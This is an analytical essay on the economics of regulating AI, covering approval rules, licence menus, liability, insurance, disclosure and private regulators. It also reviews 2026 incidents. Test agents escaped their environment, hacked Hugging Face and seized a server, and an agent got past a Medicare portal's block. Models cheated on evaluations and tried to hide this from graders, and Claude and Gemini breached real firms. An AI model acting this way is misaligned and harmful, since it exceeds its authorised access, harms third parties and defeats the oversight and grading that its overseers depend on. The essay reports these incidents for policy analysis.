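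Suppose the expected harm totals 1,212 (the 12.12 from before, times 100 users) whether 8 households have the system or all 100. A test would then bring 8 users a benefit of 80 and cause an expected harm of 1,212. The gain from a clear result is still at most about 119, so the regulator should forbid the test.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. Learning is then useless because nobody can act on it. The two-stage policy becomes a single decision, made on present evidence, to allow the release if its value, u, is at least its cost, (N + χ)h, and to forbid it otherwise. With a value of 10 and a cost of 12.12, the regulator forbids the release.

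So an approval rule still works when harm is irreversible, but the regulator can no longer learn by limited release. Its first estimate of h then matters far more, because there will be no chance to correct it, and the developer's existing in-house results also become more valuable. Further evidence would have to come from tests that do not expose the public, such as red-teaming, which the paper mentions but leaves out of its formal analysis for simplicity.

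### What competing firms tell a regulator

In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) instead study innovations that are hard to reverse and impossible to try out on a small scale, and they give artificial general intelligence as an example. The regulator has to approve or prohibit such an innovation without a trial, and the only people who understand the technology work for firms that hope to profit from it.

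In the model, one incumbent firm already leads the existing market. If the regulator approves the innovation, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market and the others earn nothing. The firms know how good every product will be, but the regulator doesn't. Firms can only recommend approval or prohibition, and they can't prove what they say.

A monopolist gives honest advice in this setting. It wins either way, so it recommends the innovation exactly when the new product is better than the old one, which is also what the regulator wants.

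Competition makes firms' recommendations less informative. A new entrant earns nothing from the existing market, so it recommends approval whenever it expects to win the new one, even if its product is harmful. The regulator learns nothing about quality from that recommendation. The incumbent never recommends a harmful innovation, because it would lose from the approval, but it also keeps quiet about good innovations when a rival would win the new market. A cautious regulator, which prohibits an innovation unless it has reason to approve it, therefore listens only to the incumbent.

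To calculate the size of the effect in a simple case, suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one. With n firms, the chance that at least one new product is better is 1 − (½)ⁿ. The regulator approves only if the incumbent has the best new product, which happens in 1/n of those cases.

| Number of firms | Chance that some new product is better | Chance that the regulator approves |
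|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 4 | 94% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

As more firms enter the race, the innovation looks better, but the regulator becomes less likely to allow it. Callander and Li conclude that a cautious regulator in this position would do best to give the incumbent a monopoly. Their historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated AM broadcasting, told the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and television. The regulator could not test the claim, and the restrictions it imposed delayed FM for decades.

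With enough firms, the expected quality of the best product becomes so high that the regulator switches to approving by default. More competition can then be good for society, but the regulator is less likely to find out when an innovation is harmful. The benefit also depends on the quality of each firm's product being independent of the others'. If every frontier model shared an undiscovered flaw, ten developers would offer no more protection than one, and Callander and Li concede that this kind of shared uncertainty could leave the risk in place.

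The paper weakens the argument that a whole sector cannot keep a secret because any one company can reveal it. Callander and Li do find an equilibrium in which all firms tell the truth and the regulator can spot a lone liar, but they set it aside because it relies on firms lobbying even when they have nothing to gain. Setting it aside seems reasonable for ordinary lobbying, but less so for AI, where a company might speak up to slow down a rival.

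They suggest three changes to the market that would help, although none would remove the problem entirely. The government could delay competition for the new product, encourage more competition in the existing market, or let firms take each other over. They also say that their model does not apply where firms can give the regulator hard evidence. A more direct remedy would be to require developers to submit results that others can check, which would change the situation the model describes. This is an argument for an information instrument, or at least for including one in the approval process.

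### Rules that make firms reveal their risk

Another approach is to design rules so that firms' choices reveal how dangerous they are. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 column for the *Wall Street Journal*, the economist Roland Fryer calls asymmetric information the basic challenge of regulation. He objects that laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, put a similar burden on every firm and so reveal little about which ones are dangerous. He also says that companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that were more meritocratic than human judgement because the legal risk was not worth it. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns hiring software, not frontier models.

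Fryer would borrow from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for people who hold private information. Regulators would offer a menu of rules and learn about each firm from its choice. In a two-track version, a firm could get lighter regulation by opening itself fully to a certified auditor. Or it could keep its secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm it causes even if it was careful.

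Suppose a safe firm expects to cause harm of 3 and a risky firm expects to cause harm of 40. An audit costs 2, and the fine for a hidden danger is 100. The safe firm chooses the audit because it is cheaper than paying 3 in liability. If auditors catch nine hidden dangers in ten, the risky firm expects to pay 92 under the audit, so it prefers liability at 40. The regulator can tell the two apart from their choices, without inspecting either in advance.

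If the auditors catch only three in ten, the risky firm expects to pay 32 and joins the safe firm in the audit track. With these numbers, the menu stops working once the detection rate falls below 38%. The menu therefore cannot replace the ability to examine a model, because it depends on auditors who can already do so. The liability track works only if firms can pay for the harm they cause, and a company with assets of 20 would cover only half of it.

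This approach also depends on firms knowing how risky they are. An overconfident developer would volunteer for the audit, which helps if the auditor finds the problem but not if nobody yet knows how to look for it.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a menu of this kind can separate firms perfectly. In its setup, the regulator can query an AI service but cannot see the model or its training data, and it has only a limited number of test results. Each provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence, and the test results determine how much the licence lets it earn, up to a cap. The regulator wants every compliant provider to find some licence worth more than the fee, and every non-compliant provider to find none.

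The simplest licence is worth the full cap to a provider that passes a test and nothing to one that fails. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a non-compliant provider with a 5% chance of passing by luck expects to earn 12.50, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. A compliant provider with a 60% chance expects to earn 150, so it enters. The regulator needs a test that non-compliant providers pass no more than 15/250, or 6%, of the time. It doesn't need to know in advance which providers are non-compliant, because they stay out on their own.

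Singh and colleagues used the same fee and cap in an experiment with software that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model trained in the ordinary way often relied on the background. A second model, trained to do well on the group of photographs it handled worst, relied on the background less. As test results accumulated, the second model's licence rose to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's never recovered the fee of 15.

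The main theorem is that perfect separation is possible if and only if the set of non-compliant test results is closed and convex (a *credal set*). "Closed" means, roughly, that the set includes its own boundary. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant patterns of results is also non-compliant.

Many sensible rules fail the second requirement. Suppose a rule requires more than 75% accuracy for both men and women. One model scores 100% for men and 60% for women, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. A provider that tosses a coin to decide which model answers each query will score 80% for both groups and pass. The regulator can't fail this provider without also failing an honest one whose single model scores 80% for both groups, because the two look identical from outside. Singh and colleagues regard the coin-tossing provider as evading the rule, though one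 could reply that both groups do get correct answers 80% of the time.

The regulator could instead set a rule about average accuracy, which would make the set of failures convex. But the model that scored 100% for men and 60% for women averages 80%, so it would get a licence, and the rule would no longer protect women. The same difficulty arises when a provider can break a law by failing any one of several requirements. The combined set of failures is usually not convex, even if each requirement is enforceable alone. A law for frontier developers that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would probably have this problem.

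The theorem also assumes that providers know how their systems will perform and act on expected profit. An optimistic provider, like those Guerreiro and colleagues describe, would pay the fee and enter the market anyway. The scheme also depends on the results revealing the danger, and a finite sample of queries may easily miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Finally, the regulator can only grant or refuse access to customers, so the scheme gives it no leverage over internal deployment.

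## The case for liability, insurance and private markets

A capped test or a menu of licences still requires an official to decide in advance what counts as safe enough. Liability law makes companies pay for harm after they cause it, so each company has to decide for itself how careful to be.

The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when liability works better than regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares the two on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

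A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the mathematics. A firm spends x on care and then has a chance p(x) of causing harm h. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry, so it sets a single standard that suits the average firm. Under liability, a firm that expects to pay for all the harm will choose the optimal x without having to tell anyone what h is.

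Suppose that half of all firms would cause $49 million of harm in an accident and the other half $289 million, and that spending $x million on care cuts the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x). The last column shows the cost of care plus the expected harm, averaged over the two kinds of firm.

| Policy | Care by safer firm ($m) | Care by riskier firm ($m) | Average cost to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
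| Liability, firms can pay in full | 6 | 16 | 23 |
| One standard for all firms | 12 | 12 | 25 |
| Liability, firms have assets of $49m | 6 | 6 | 30 |

The first row shows the best possible outcome. The standard makes the safer firm spend too much and lets the riskier firm spend too little. Liability produces the worst outcome when the riskier firm can't pay, because that firm then ignores most of the harm it might do.

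These figures assume strict liability. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) points out that a court then needs to observe only the harm. But the law mostly uses negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care. The court has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the firm took. An AI regulator lacks much the same facts, so negligence postpones the information problem until the trial.

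Negligence liability also lets firms do too much of a risky activity, because courts usually judge the care a firm took and not the scale of its activity. A developer that took proper care with each model could release far more models than society would want, and owe nothing when one of them caused harm.

### Liability for a catastrophe

Shavell's four grounds give a mixed answer for AI in general, but for catastrophic risks most of them favour regulation.

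*Knowledge* is the strongest ground for liability, since a developer usually knows more than officials about its own model. But officials may know more about the world. For example, an intelligence agency might know which step in making a pathogen a terrorist group has failed at, and therefore how dangerous it would be for a chatbot to explain that step. Shavell extends his model to a similar case, in which the regulator knows a component of the harm that firms don't. Firms that underestimate this component take too little care even when they are liable, much as optimistic developers do under a tax on realised harm. A safety standard can correct the mistake.

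*Ability to pay* is a much bigger problem. In the model, a firm with assets y acts as if the harm were never greater than y. A developer with assets of $500 billion would therefore have no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one. Making shareholders or a parent company liable would help a little. Governments could also require minimum assets or insurance, as some already do for driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking (Shavell 2005). But a developer required to hold $10 trillion would have to close. A tax on expected harm avoids this problem because the firm pays a small amount each year instead of an impossible amount once, but somebody has to estimate the expected harm in advance.

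Developers are likely to *escape suit* when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. Suppose an anonymous attacker uses one of five models to write the malware that shuts down a hospital. The hospital may never find out which model, because the evidence is in a log on the developer's server. The textbook correction is to raise damages in proportion, so that if victims successfully sue one time in ten, the court awards ten times the harm. That makes sense for small harms, but it also means that a harm one-tenth as large is enough to exhaust the firm's assets.

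A developer can also lower its chance of being sued by keeping poor records or saying nothing about an incident. Liability can therefore create a new motive to withhold information from victims and judges, so it would work better with mandatory incident reporting.

*Administrative cost* favours liability, because nobody has to investigate unless harm occurs. Shavell (2012) shows that this makes the negligence rule inherently cheaper to administer than regulation and lets courts examine each case in more detail. Lawsuits cost on average a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. The saving from liability is worth little for a catastrophe, since it comes from not checking anyone's precautions until after the disaster. A near miss injures nobody, so it would not normally reach a court.

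Shavell concludes that the state should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment, and leave the typical accident mainly to liability. Catastrophic AI risk looks like the first kind of problem, and bad advice from a tax chatbot looks like the second. In his model, it is usually best to combine the two policies, with a lower safety standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier firms to do more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing only when limited assets or a low chance of being sued weaken it so much that no firm goes beyond the standard. I expect this to be true of frontier developers for the worst disasters, but not for everyday harms.

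Courts also make mistakes, which Shavell's basic model leaves out. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable verdicts discourage firms from innovating and entering the market. Where that activity is worth more to society than to the firm, society may benefit if regulators find out in advance how risky firms are, set safety standards accordingly, and reduce or remove liability for firms that comply. In this model, liability works properly only if the regulator has that information first.

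### When silence counts as bad news

Liability makes use of what firms know without making it public. Another economic argument, now known as *unravelling*, suggests that firms may disclose it voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981.

If four developers' models score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test, customers who don't know the individual scores will treat every model as a 60, the average. The developer with 90 gains by publishing its result. Customers then know that the remaining three average 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That lowers the average of the silent firms to 40, so the developer with 50 also publishes. Three of the four have then disclosed their scores without a law requiring it, and customers can infer that the silent developer has the lowest score.

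The argument holds only if customers can verify a firm's claims and disclosure costs the firm nothing. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in other industries unravelling is often incomplete, because sellers publish selectively, bury bad results or make their products hard to compare. Makers of healthy food use voluntary nutrition labels, for instance, but makers of unhealthy food often don't. AI developers can similarly publicise only the benchmarks on which they do well. Disclosure can also cost them money by revealing trade secrets or exposing them to legal claims.

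The most important condition for AI is that everyone must know the silent firm has something to disclose. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer tested for a particular danger and disliked the result, or never tested for it.

If the example also includes four developers whose models match the first four in quality but who haven't run the test, those four stay silent because they have nothing to publish. The tested developers with 90 and 70 still disclose, but the other two can now hide among the untested. The six silent developers' models average about 53, so the developer with a 50 does better by saying nothing. Unravelling stops halfway, and the two worst results stay hidden.

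A government could restart the process by requiring every developer to state which tests it has run. That would itself be a disclosure mandate, and Polinsky and Shavell have argued that requiring developers to disclose the results too may weaken their incentive to test. Alternatively, a regulator could presume the worst about any model whose developer hasn't provided good evidence, and refuse to approve it. Metcalf and Weisbach's border tax uses a milder presumption, that emissions are average. But a government can't order customers to be suspicious, and an approval rule returns the job of judging models to the regulator.

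### A market with good and bad AI systems

In his 1970 theory of the market for lemons, George Akerlof argued that buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons" in American slang) will pay only an average price, which drives sellers of good cars out of the market. Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose between AI systems in a market of this kind.

They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time.

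Different groups faced three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems. Some saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy score from testing. The score was imperfect because a third of the lemons scored high. A benchmark group facing nine lemons saw data quality as well, which identified every lemon with certainty.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a high-scoring system is a lemon | Gain from showing accuracy scores, in coins per ten decisions |
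|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 36 |
| 6 | 33% | 24 |
| 9 | 75% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

The scores didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped those who delegated avoid lemons. The benefit shrank as lemons became more common, because a high-scoring system was then more likely to be a lemon. With nine lemons, three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons, so people would have done better to trust themselves.

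Full information raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions in the nine-lemon market. Participants could see which system was right 90% of the time, but they still delegated only 58% of their decisions, which cost them 147 coins on average over the whole experiment. Without information, participants learned little about how many lemons there were, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right.

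The experiment is good evidence that partial disclosure can help users and that experience is a poor substitute for it. But it is about users rather than regulators, and the researchers decided what to disclose, so it can't show whether real developers would volunteer the information. Users also want a system that gives correct answers, which is different from one that is safe for everyone else, since the most accurate chemistry assistant might be the most useful one to a poisoner.

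### Insurers, auditors, buyers and investors

Professionals with money at stake may be better placed than ordinary users to judge AI systems. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) look to insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors to do so. They treat standardised disclosure as the foundation for this scrutiny, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

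**Insurance** puts a price on a firm's risk. In the earlier example, a fair premium for the riskier firm is $17 million if it spends $16 million on care. If it cut that spending to $6 million, its premium would rise to about $41 million, more than wiping out the savings. But this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and a fully insured firm has no reason to spend anything on care. Shavell explains that insurers respond by offering only partial cover, which preserves some incentive but usually leaves firms less careful than they should be.

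Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters, where higher premiums led owners to install new roofs. A neural network is much harder to inspect than a roof, and they accept that the opacity of AI systems is a severe obstacle. Many businesses also build on the same few models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. They suggest that catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could eventually carry some of that risk. Investors would also need an estimate of the risk before buying the bonds.

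An insurer can demand test results and logs as a condition of cover, so insurance could partly replace a disclosure law. But the insurer has no reason to pass them on to the regulator, and it can't price a risk without some record of past losses, which mandatory incident reports could provide. The firms that most need cover also may not buy it. A firm with $49 million in assets that could cause $289 million of harm expects to spend $13 million on care and damages if it is uninsured. Full cover would raise the total to $33 million, so the government would probably have to make insurance compulsory.

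**Auditing** produces information directly. An outside examiner checks a company's claims and often publishes the result, which gives the company a reason to meet the standard. Unless the law requires an audit, developers can choose whether to have one, what it covers and who carries it out. The public then has to infer why some developers decline, which raises the same difficulties as the unravelling argument.

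**Procurement** gives large customers bargaining power. A bank can refuse to buy a model until it has seen the safety tests. According to Tomei and colleagues, some AI providers have already offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep up sales. That protects customers, but bystanders have no contract to negotiate, and when a developer deploys a model internally, there is no buyer to demand safety tests.

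**Due diligence** is the investigation that investors carry out before they commit money. The paper values an AI investment as

E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain the return is, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the expected return is 100, the uncertainty is 60 and λ is 0.5. The investment is worth 70. If credible disclosure reduced the uncertainty to 20, it would be worth 90, so a developer with good news has a financial reason to share it.

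As Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, E(X) in the formula is a private return, so it doesn't include harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. A model that could do enormous damage at no cost to its investors would look as attractive to them as a safe one. Liability would bring some of that damage into the calculation, but only up to what the company could pay. Tomei and colleagues add that investors care less about uncertainty during an AI boom, when their caution would be most useful.

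### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose giving private companies a more formal role. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. They first published the idea in 2019.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide what the rules should achieve. They propose that a government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency while meeting the same public standard, and those that failed to meet it would lose their licences.

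One proposal uses biological weapons as its example for frontier models. The government would set a date after which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would decide which red-teaming companies qualify by judging whether a company's methods justify high confidence that attackers can't get a model to help with certain toxins. The standard would start as a general principle and become more specific as the experts learned what works.

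The best argument for this scheme is that a guaranteed market for testing would give investors a reason to fund better tests, which would supply missing information. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research is about safety, and they doubt that public agencies are good at inventing technology. In the two-failure model, the guaranteed market is an alternative to a research subsidy, and the developers whose models need testing pay for it.

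Private regulators may not have enough customers. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI, and frontier development is close to that. They also worry that private regulators would help their clients cheat, since those clients pay them. Credit rating agencies failed in this role before the 2008 financial crisis, when they had neither formal government oversight nor liability for their errors. Boeing certified much of its own work on the 737 MAX under a badly underfunded US aviation regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed.

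Private regulators would get much of their information by contract, so the state would not have to collect all of it. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, though they accept that the government would still need its own experts and a proper budget.

Judging those regulators by outcomes would work reasonably well for cars, which crash often enough to produce statistics, but it would be much harder for rare disasters. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a laxer regulator's have a 1-in-100 chance. After ten years, the lax regulator would have a 90% chance of a clean record, and it would probably have been cheaper. To tell the two apart in time, the government would have to examine how each one tests, which means seeing the developers' results as well as the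 regulators' reports.

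## Do developers know more than regulators, or are both ignorant?

A developer's test results help a government only if the tests found the danger. On the shared-ignorance view, tests often miss it, and developers discover what their models can do late and partly by accident. Regulators would then learn little from making developers disclose everything they know. Developers would also lack most of the information that regulators lack, and the two-failure model already covers this as underprovided research.

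### The case that nobody knows

The best recent evidence for this view is a developer's account of its own accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was meant to measure whether a model could find and exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents looked for the answers online instead. They also left each other notes on a shared internal server, swapped tools and settled conflicts over who was doing what. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and it wasn't testing for that ability or expecting it.

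Some of this behaviour had developed during training, but OpenAI learned this only afterwards, when it reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had become more common during their training runs.

Test scores are also uncertain evidence of risk. A model that finds the answer online gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown, and OpenAI's models sometimes tried to hide the cheating from the automated grader, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it found altered the records its graders rely on. Results depend on the test conditions too. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A regulator with both figures would still have to decide which one describes the risk. The lower figure may be right for a product, but the higher one is more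 relevant to a research model that staff run without those protections.

Developers also disagree about what a bad result means. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations when they were supposed to be attacking fictional ones. One model stopped once it realised its target was real, but Anthropic thought even that model had gone too far. Google's Gemini model also broke into three real companies during tests and stopped when it realised its mistake, but Google said the model had "acted appropriately". Because developers can judge such similar conduct so differently, a regulator can't simply adopt the developer's verdict.

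Anthropic writes that safety testing comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Weak tests greatly reduce what disclosure is worth. In the earlier example, a certain kind of model had a 30% chance of being dangerous, the harm would be 100, a strict rule would cost 40, and learning the truth was worth 18. Suppose the regulator instead gets results from a test that flags 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. It would apply the rule to the flagged models, which are 39% of the total, and leave the rest alone. Dangerous models that pass the test make up 12% of the total, so the average cost is

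0.39 × 40 + 0.12 × 100 = 27.6.

Doing nothing means a loss of 30, so the test results are worth only 2.4. They would be worth nothing if the test were no better than a coin toss.

A company may not know what its own systems have done. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, because it did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. A law requiring OpenAI to disclose everything it knew that day about the attacker's identity would have produced no information.

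### What only developers can see

That example shows that a developer can be ignorant, but not that a regulator could find out as easily. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, which no regulator had, and needed only to connect them with the attack.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this difference is greatest for internal deployment. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Regulators can learn from all of them without the developer's help. A model that only the developer's staff use produces none of this evidence. Outsiders can't reliably tell which internal systems exist, what those systems can do, how staff use them, or whether the company follows its own safety procedures.

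Internal systems may also be riskier than public ones. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal model read and change their code, start training runs or direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot could do. And because no customer depends on a stable version, staff can alter an internal system continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but if the company judged each change to be minor, none would have triggered a disclosure.

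US government inspectors work on site at nuclear power plants and see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before they begin testing. AI developers' duties, by contrast, mostly begin when they release a model to outsiders.

Kwon and Casper looked for the same weakness in rules from the European Union, California and New York, and in a bill in the US Congress. The problem is most obvious in the federal bill. Officials could demand a developer's code, training data and the model itself, but first they would have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about, and they would need that same authority to find out. A company could run a very capable system internally for years without officials discovering it, unless an employee spoke up.

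New York requires large developers to register, so officials know whom to ask, but they don't learn from registration what those companies are running. Both New York and California require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and neither provides for independent checks of the summaries. Neither state defines how much internal use is "extensive" enough to require a risk review. In the EU, developers must provide detailed reports on a model's capabilities when they put it on the market. If a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety process.

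In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. A regulator that learned about models only when they reached the market would not have known about it.

The incident qualifies Kwon and Casper's claim that purely internal systems generate no outside signals. An internal system can produce a very noticeable signal if it gets out, but that signal may not identify the developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company's staff worked out within days that autonomous agents had carried out the attack. They still couldn't tell which model the agents ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download.

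OpenAI also decided how much outsiders could investigate afterwards. It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own published report lists earlier warning signs, from 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, but the limit left the company as the only source for the period in which it might have prevented the attack.

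Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, so their paper is good evidence that regulators lack ways to find out about internal systems, but it can't show how much developers know and keep to themselves. The best available evidence of that is how long developers took to discover and report their accidents.

### The incidents of 2026

*Time to discovery* is how long a developer takes to learn of an incident after it happens. *Time to report* is how long the developer then takes to tell the authorities. Press accounts often give only the total, so readers can't tell how much of the delay passed before the developer knew about the incident and how much passed after.

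OpenAI and Anthropic themselves published the dates for the Hugging Face attack and the Claude incidents. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and the dates for that breach come mostly from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The only sources for Gemini are statements by Google and its testing contractor, quoted by news outlets. A blank cell means no date is known.

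| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned of it | Time to discovery | Authorities told | Time to report | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days | | | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | up to 54 days | 10 September | at least 29 days | Late September, by the Australian government |
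| Three test breaches (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | about 3–4 months for the earliest | | | 30 July |
| Three test breaches (Google) | May | Late July | about 2–3 months | | | 18 September |

In all four cases, the developer took more than a week to find out what its own models had done, and in three of them it probably took well over a month. These delays suggest that the developer lacked information, which supports the shared-ignorance view.

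However, when developers discovered the incidents seems to have depended less on how well hidden the incidents were than on when the developers started looking. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents, which it had not noticed for months. The review covered 141,006 test runs. The four incidents happened between April and July, yet the developers learned of them all within about three weeks, from 20 July to 12 August.

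This is a problem for the division between missing and withheld information. Before 24 July nobody knew about Claude's break-ins, so they count as missing information. But a university with a research grant could not have uncovered them, because only Anthropic and its contractor had access to the transcripts. In such cases the asymmetry is in access to the evidence, even when developers and regulators are equally ignorant of what it contains.

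Disclosure also helped produce information that developers didn't have. Anthropic started its review because of an announcement OpenAI had made two days earlier. It found that the fault lay in tests run with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills for several developers, and it notified Irregular on 27 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told four developers in late July that the same issue had affected their models. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had known about the fault before its review, so OpenAI's announcement probably led indirectly to Google learning that Gemini was affected. The shared-ignorance view doesn't account for the fact that a company that knows little about its own models can still tell other companies where to look.

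**Hugging Face.** Almost all of this delay came before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to those agents. OpenAI did not at first connect an internal alert on 19 July to the attack. The two companies made the link on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. The Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* is accurate about the total, but it suggests that OpenAI waited to tell Hugging Face after learning of its agents' role, which OpenAI's own account contradicts.

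Parts of OpenAI had noticed something much earlier, when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents in the same kind of test, which were using an internal server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the server with administrator-level access. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the following day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the messages at the time, and concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

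The nine-day time to discovery is therefore accurate for the attack, but it makes OpenAI look quicker to recognize the danger than it was. The June and July events were near misses, and the staff who handled them knew things that a regulator would have wanted to know two weeks before anyone outside the company was harmed. That information hadn't reached the people who could have acted on it, though as far as anyone can tell, no one deliberately withheld it.

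The **Medicare** break-in is the clearest case of withheld information. The agent was researching public spending on medicine, and when the portal blocked it, it found a way in and read files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of runs, and emailed the government on 10 September. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained of an 84-day delay, but that count starts from the US date and ends on the Australian one. On Australian time the delay was 83 days. OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for up to 54 of those days and knew about it for at least 29 before telling the government.

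According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI explained the second part as time spent "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable in a review that large. But OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations that Claude had broken into, so four weeks looks long by the industry's own standard. Hugging Face, however, was already investigating and had disclosed the attack publicly, while no one in the Australian government knew there was anything to ask about. One pair of cases can't establish that OpenAI told Hugging Face sooner because the company already knew about the attack, though the theory of withheld information would predict this.

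Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September and left this case out. OpenAI's policy puts incidents that affect third parties on a slower track. Security is a good reason to keep a weakness from the public until its owner has fixed it, and an Australian official also wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. But security is not a reason to keep the weakness from its owner, who can't fix it without knowing about it.

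The government then lost time too. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out on 19 September, nine days after the email. Faster disclosure would have helped less than it seems, because the government had no quick way to get the message to the right people.

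Irregular told Google about the Gemini incidents at the end of July, and Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, about seven weeks later. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Google disclosed nothing publicly until the newspaper contacted it. Google said this was because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google also says it notified the three companies and federal authorities, but the date is unknown. If it told the authorities in July, it kept the information from the public but not from the government, whereas if it told them in September, it was silent for longer than in the Medicare case.

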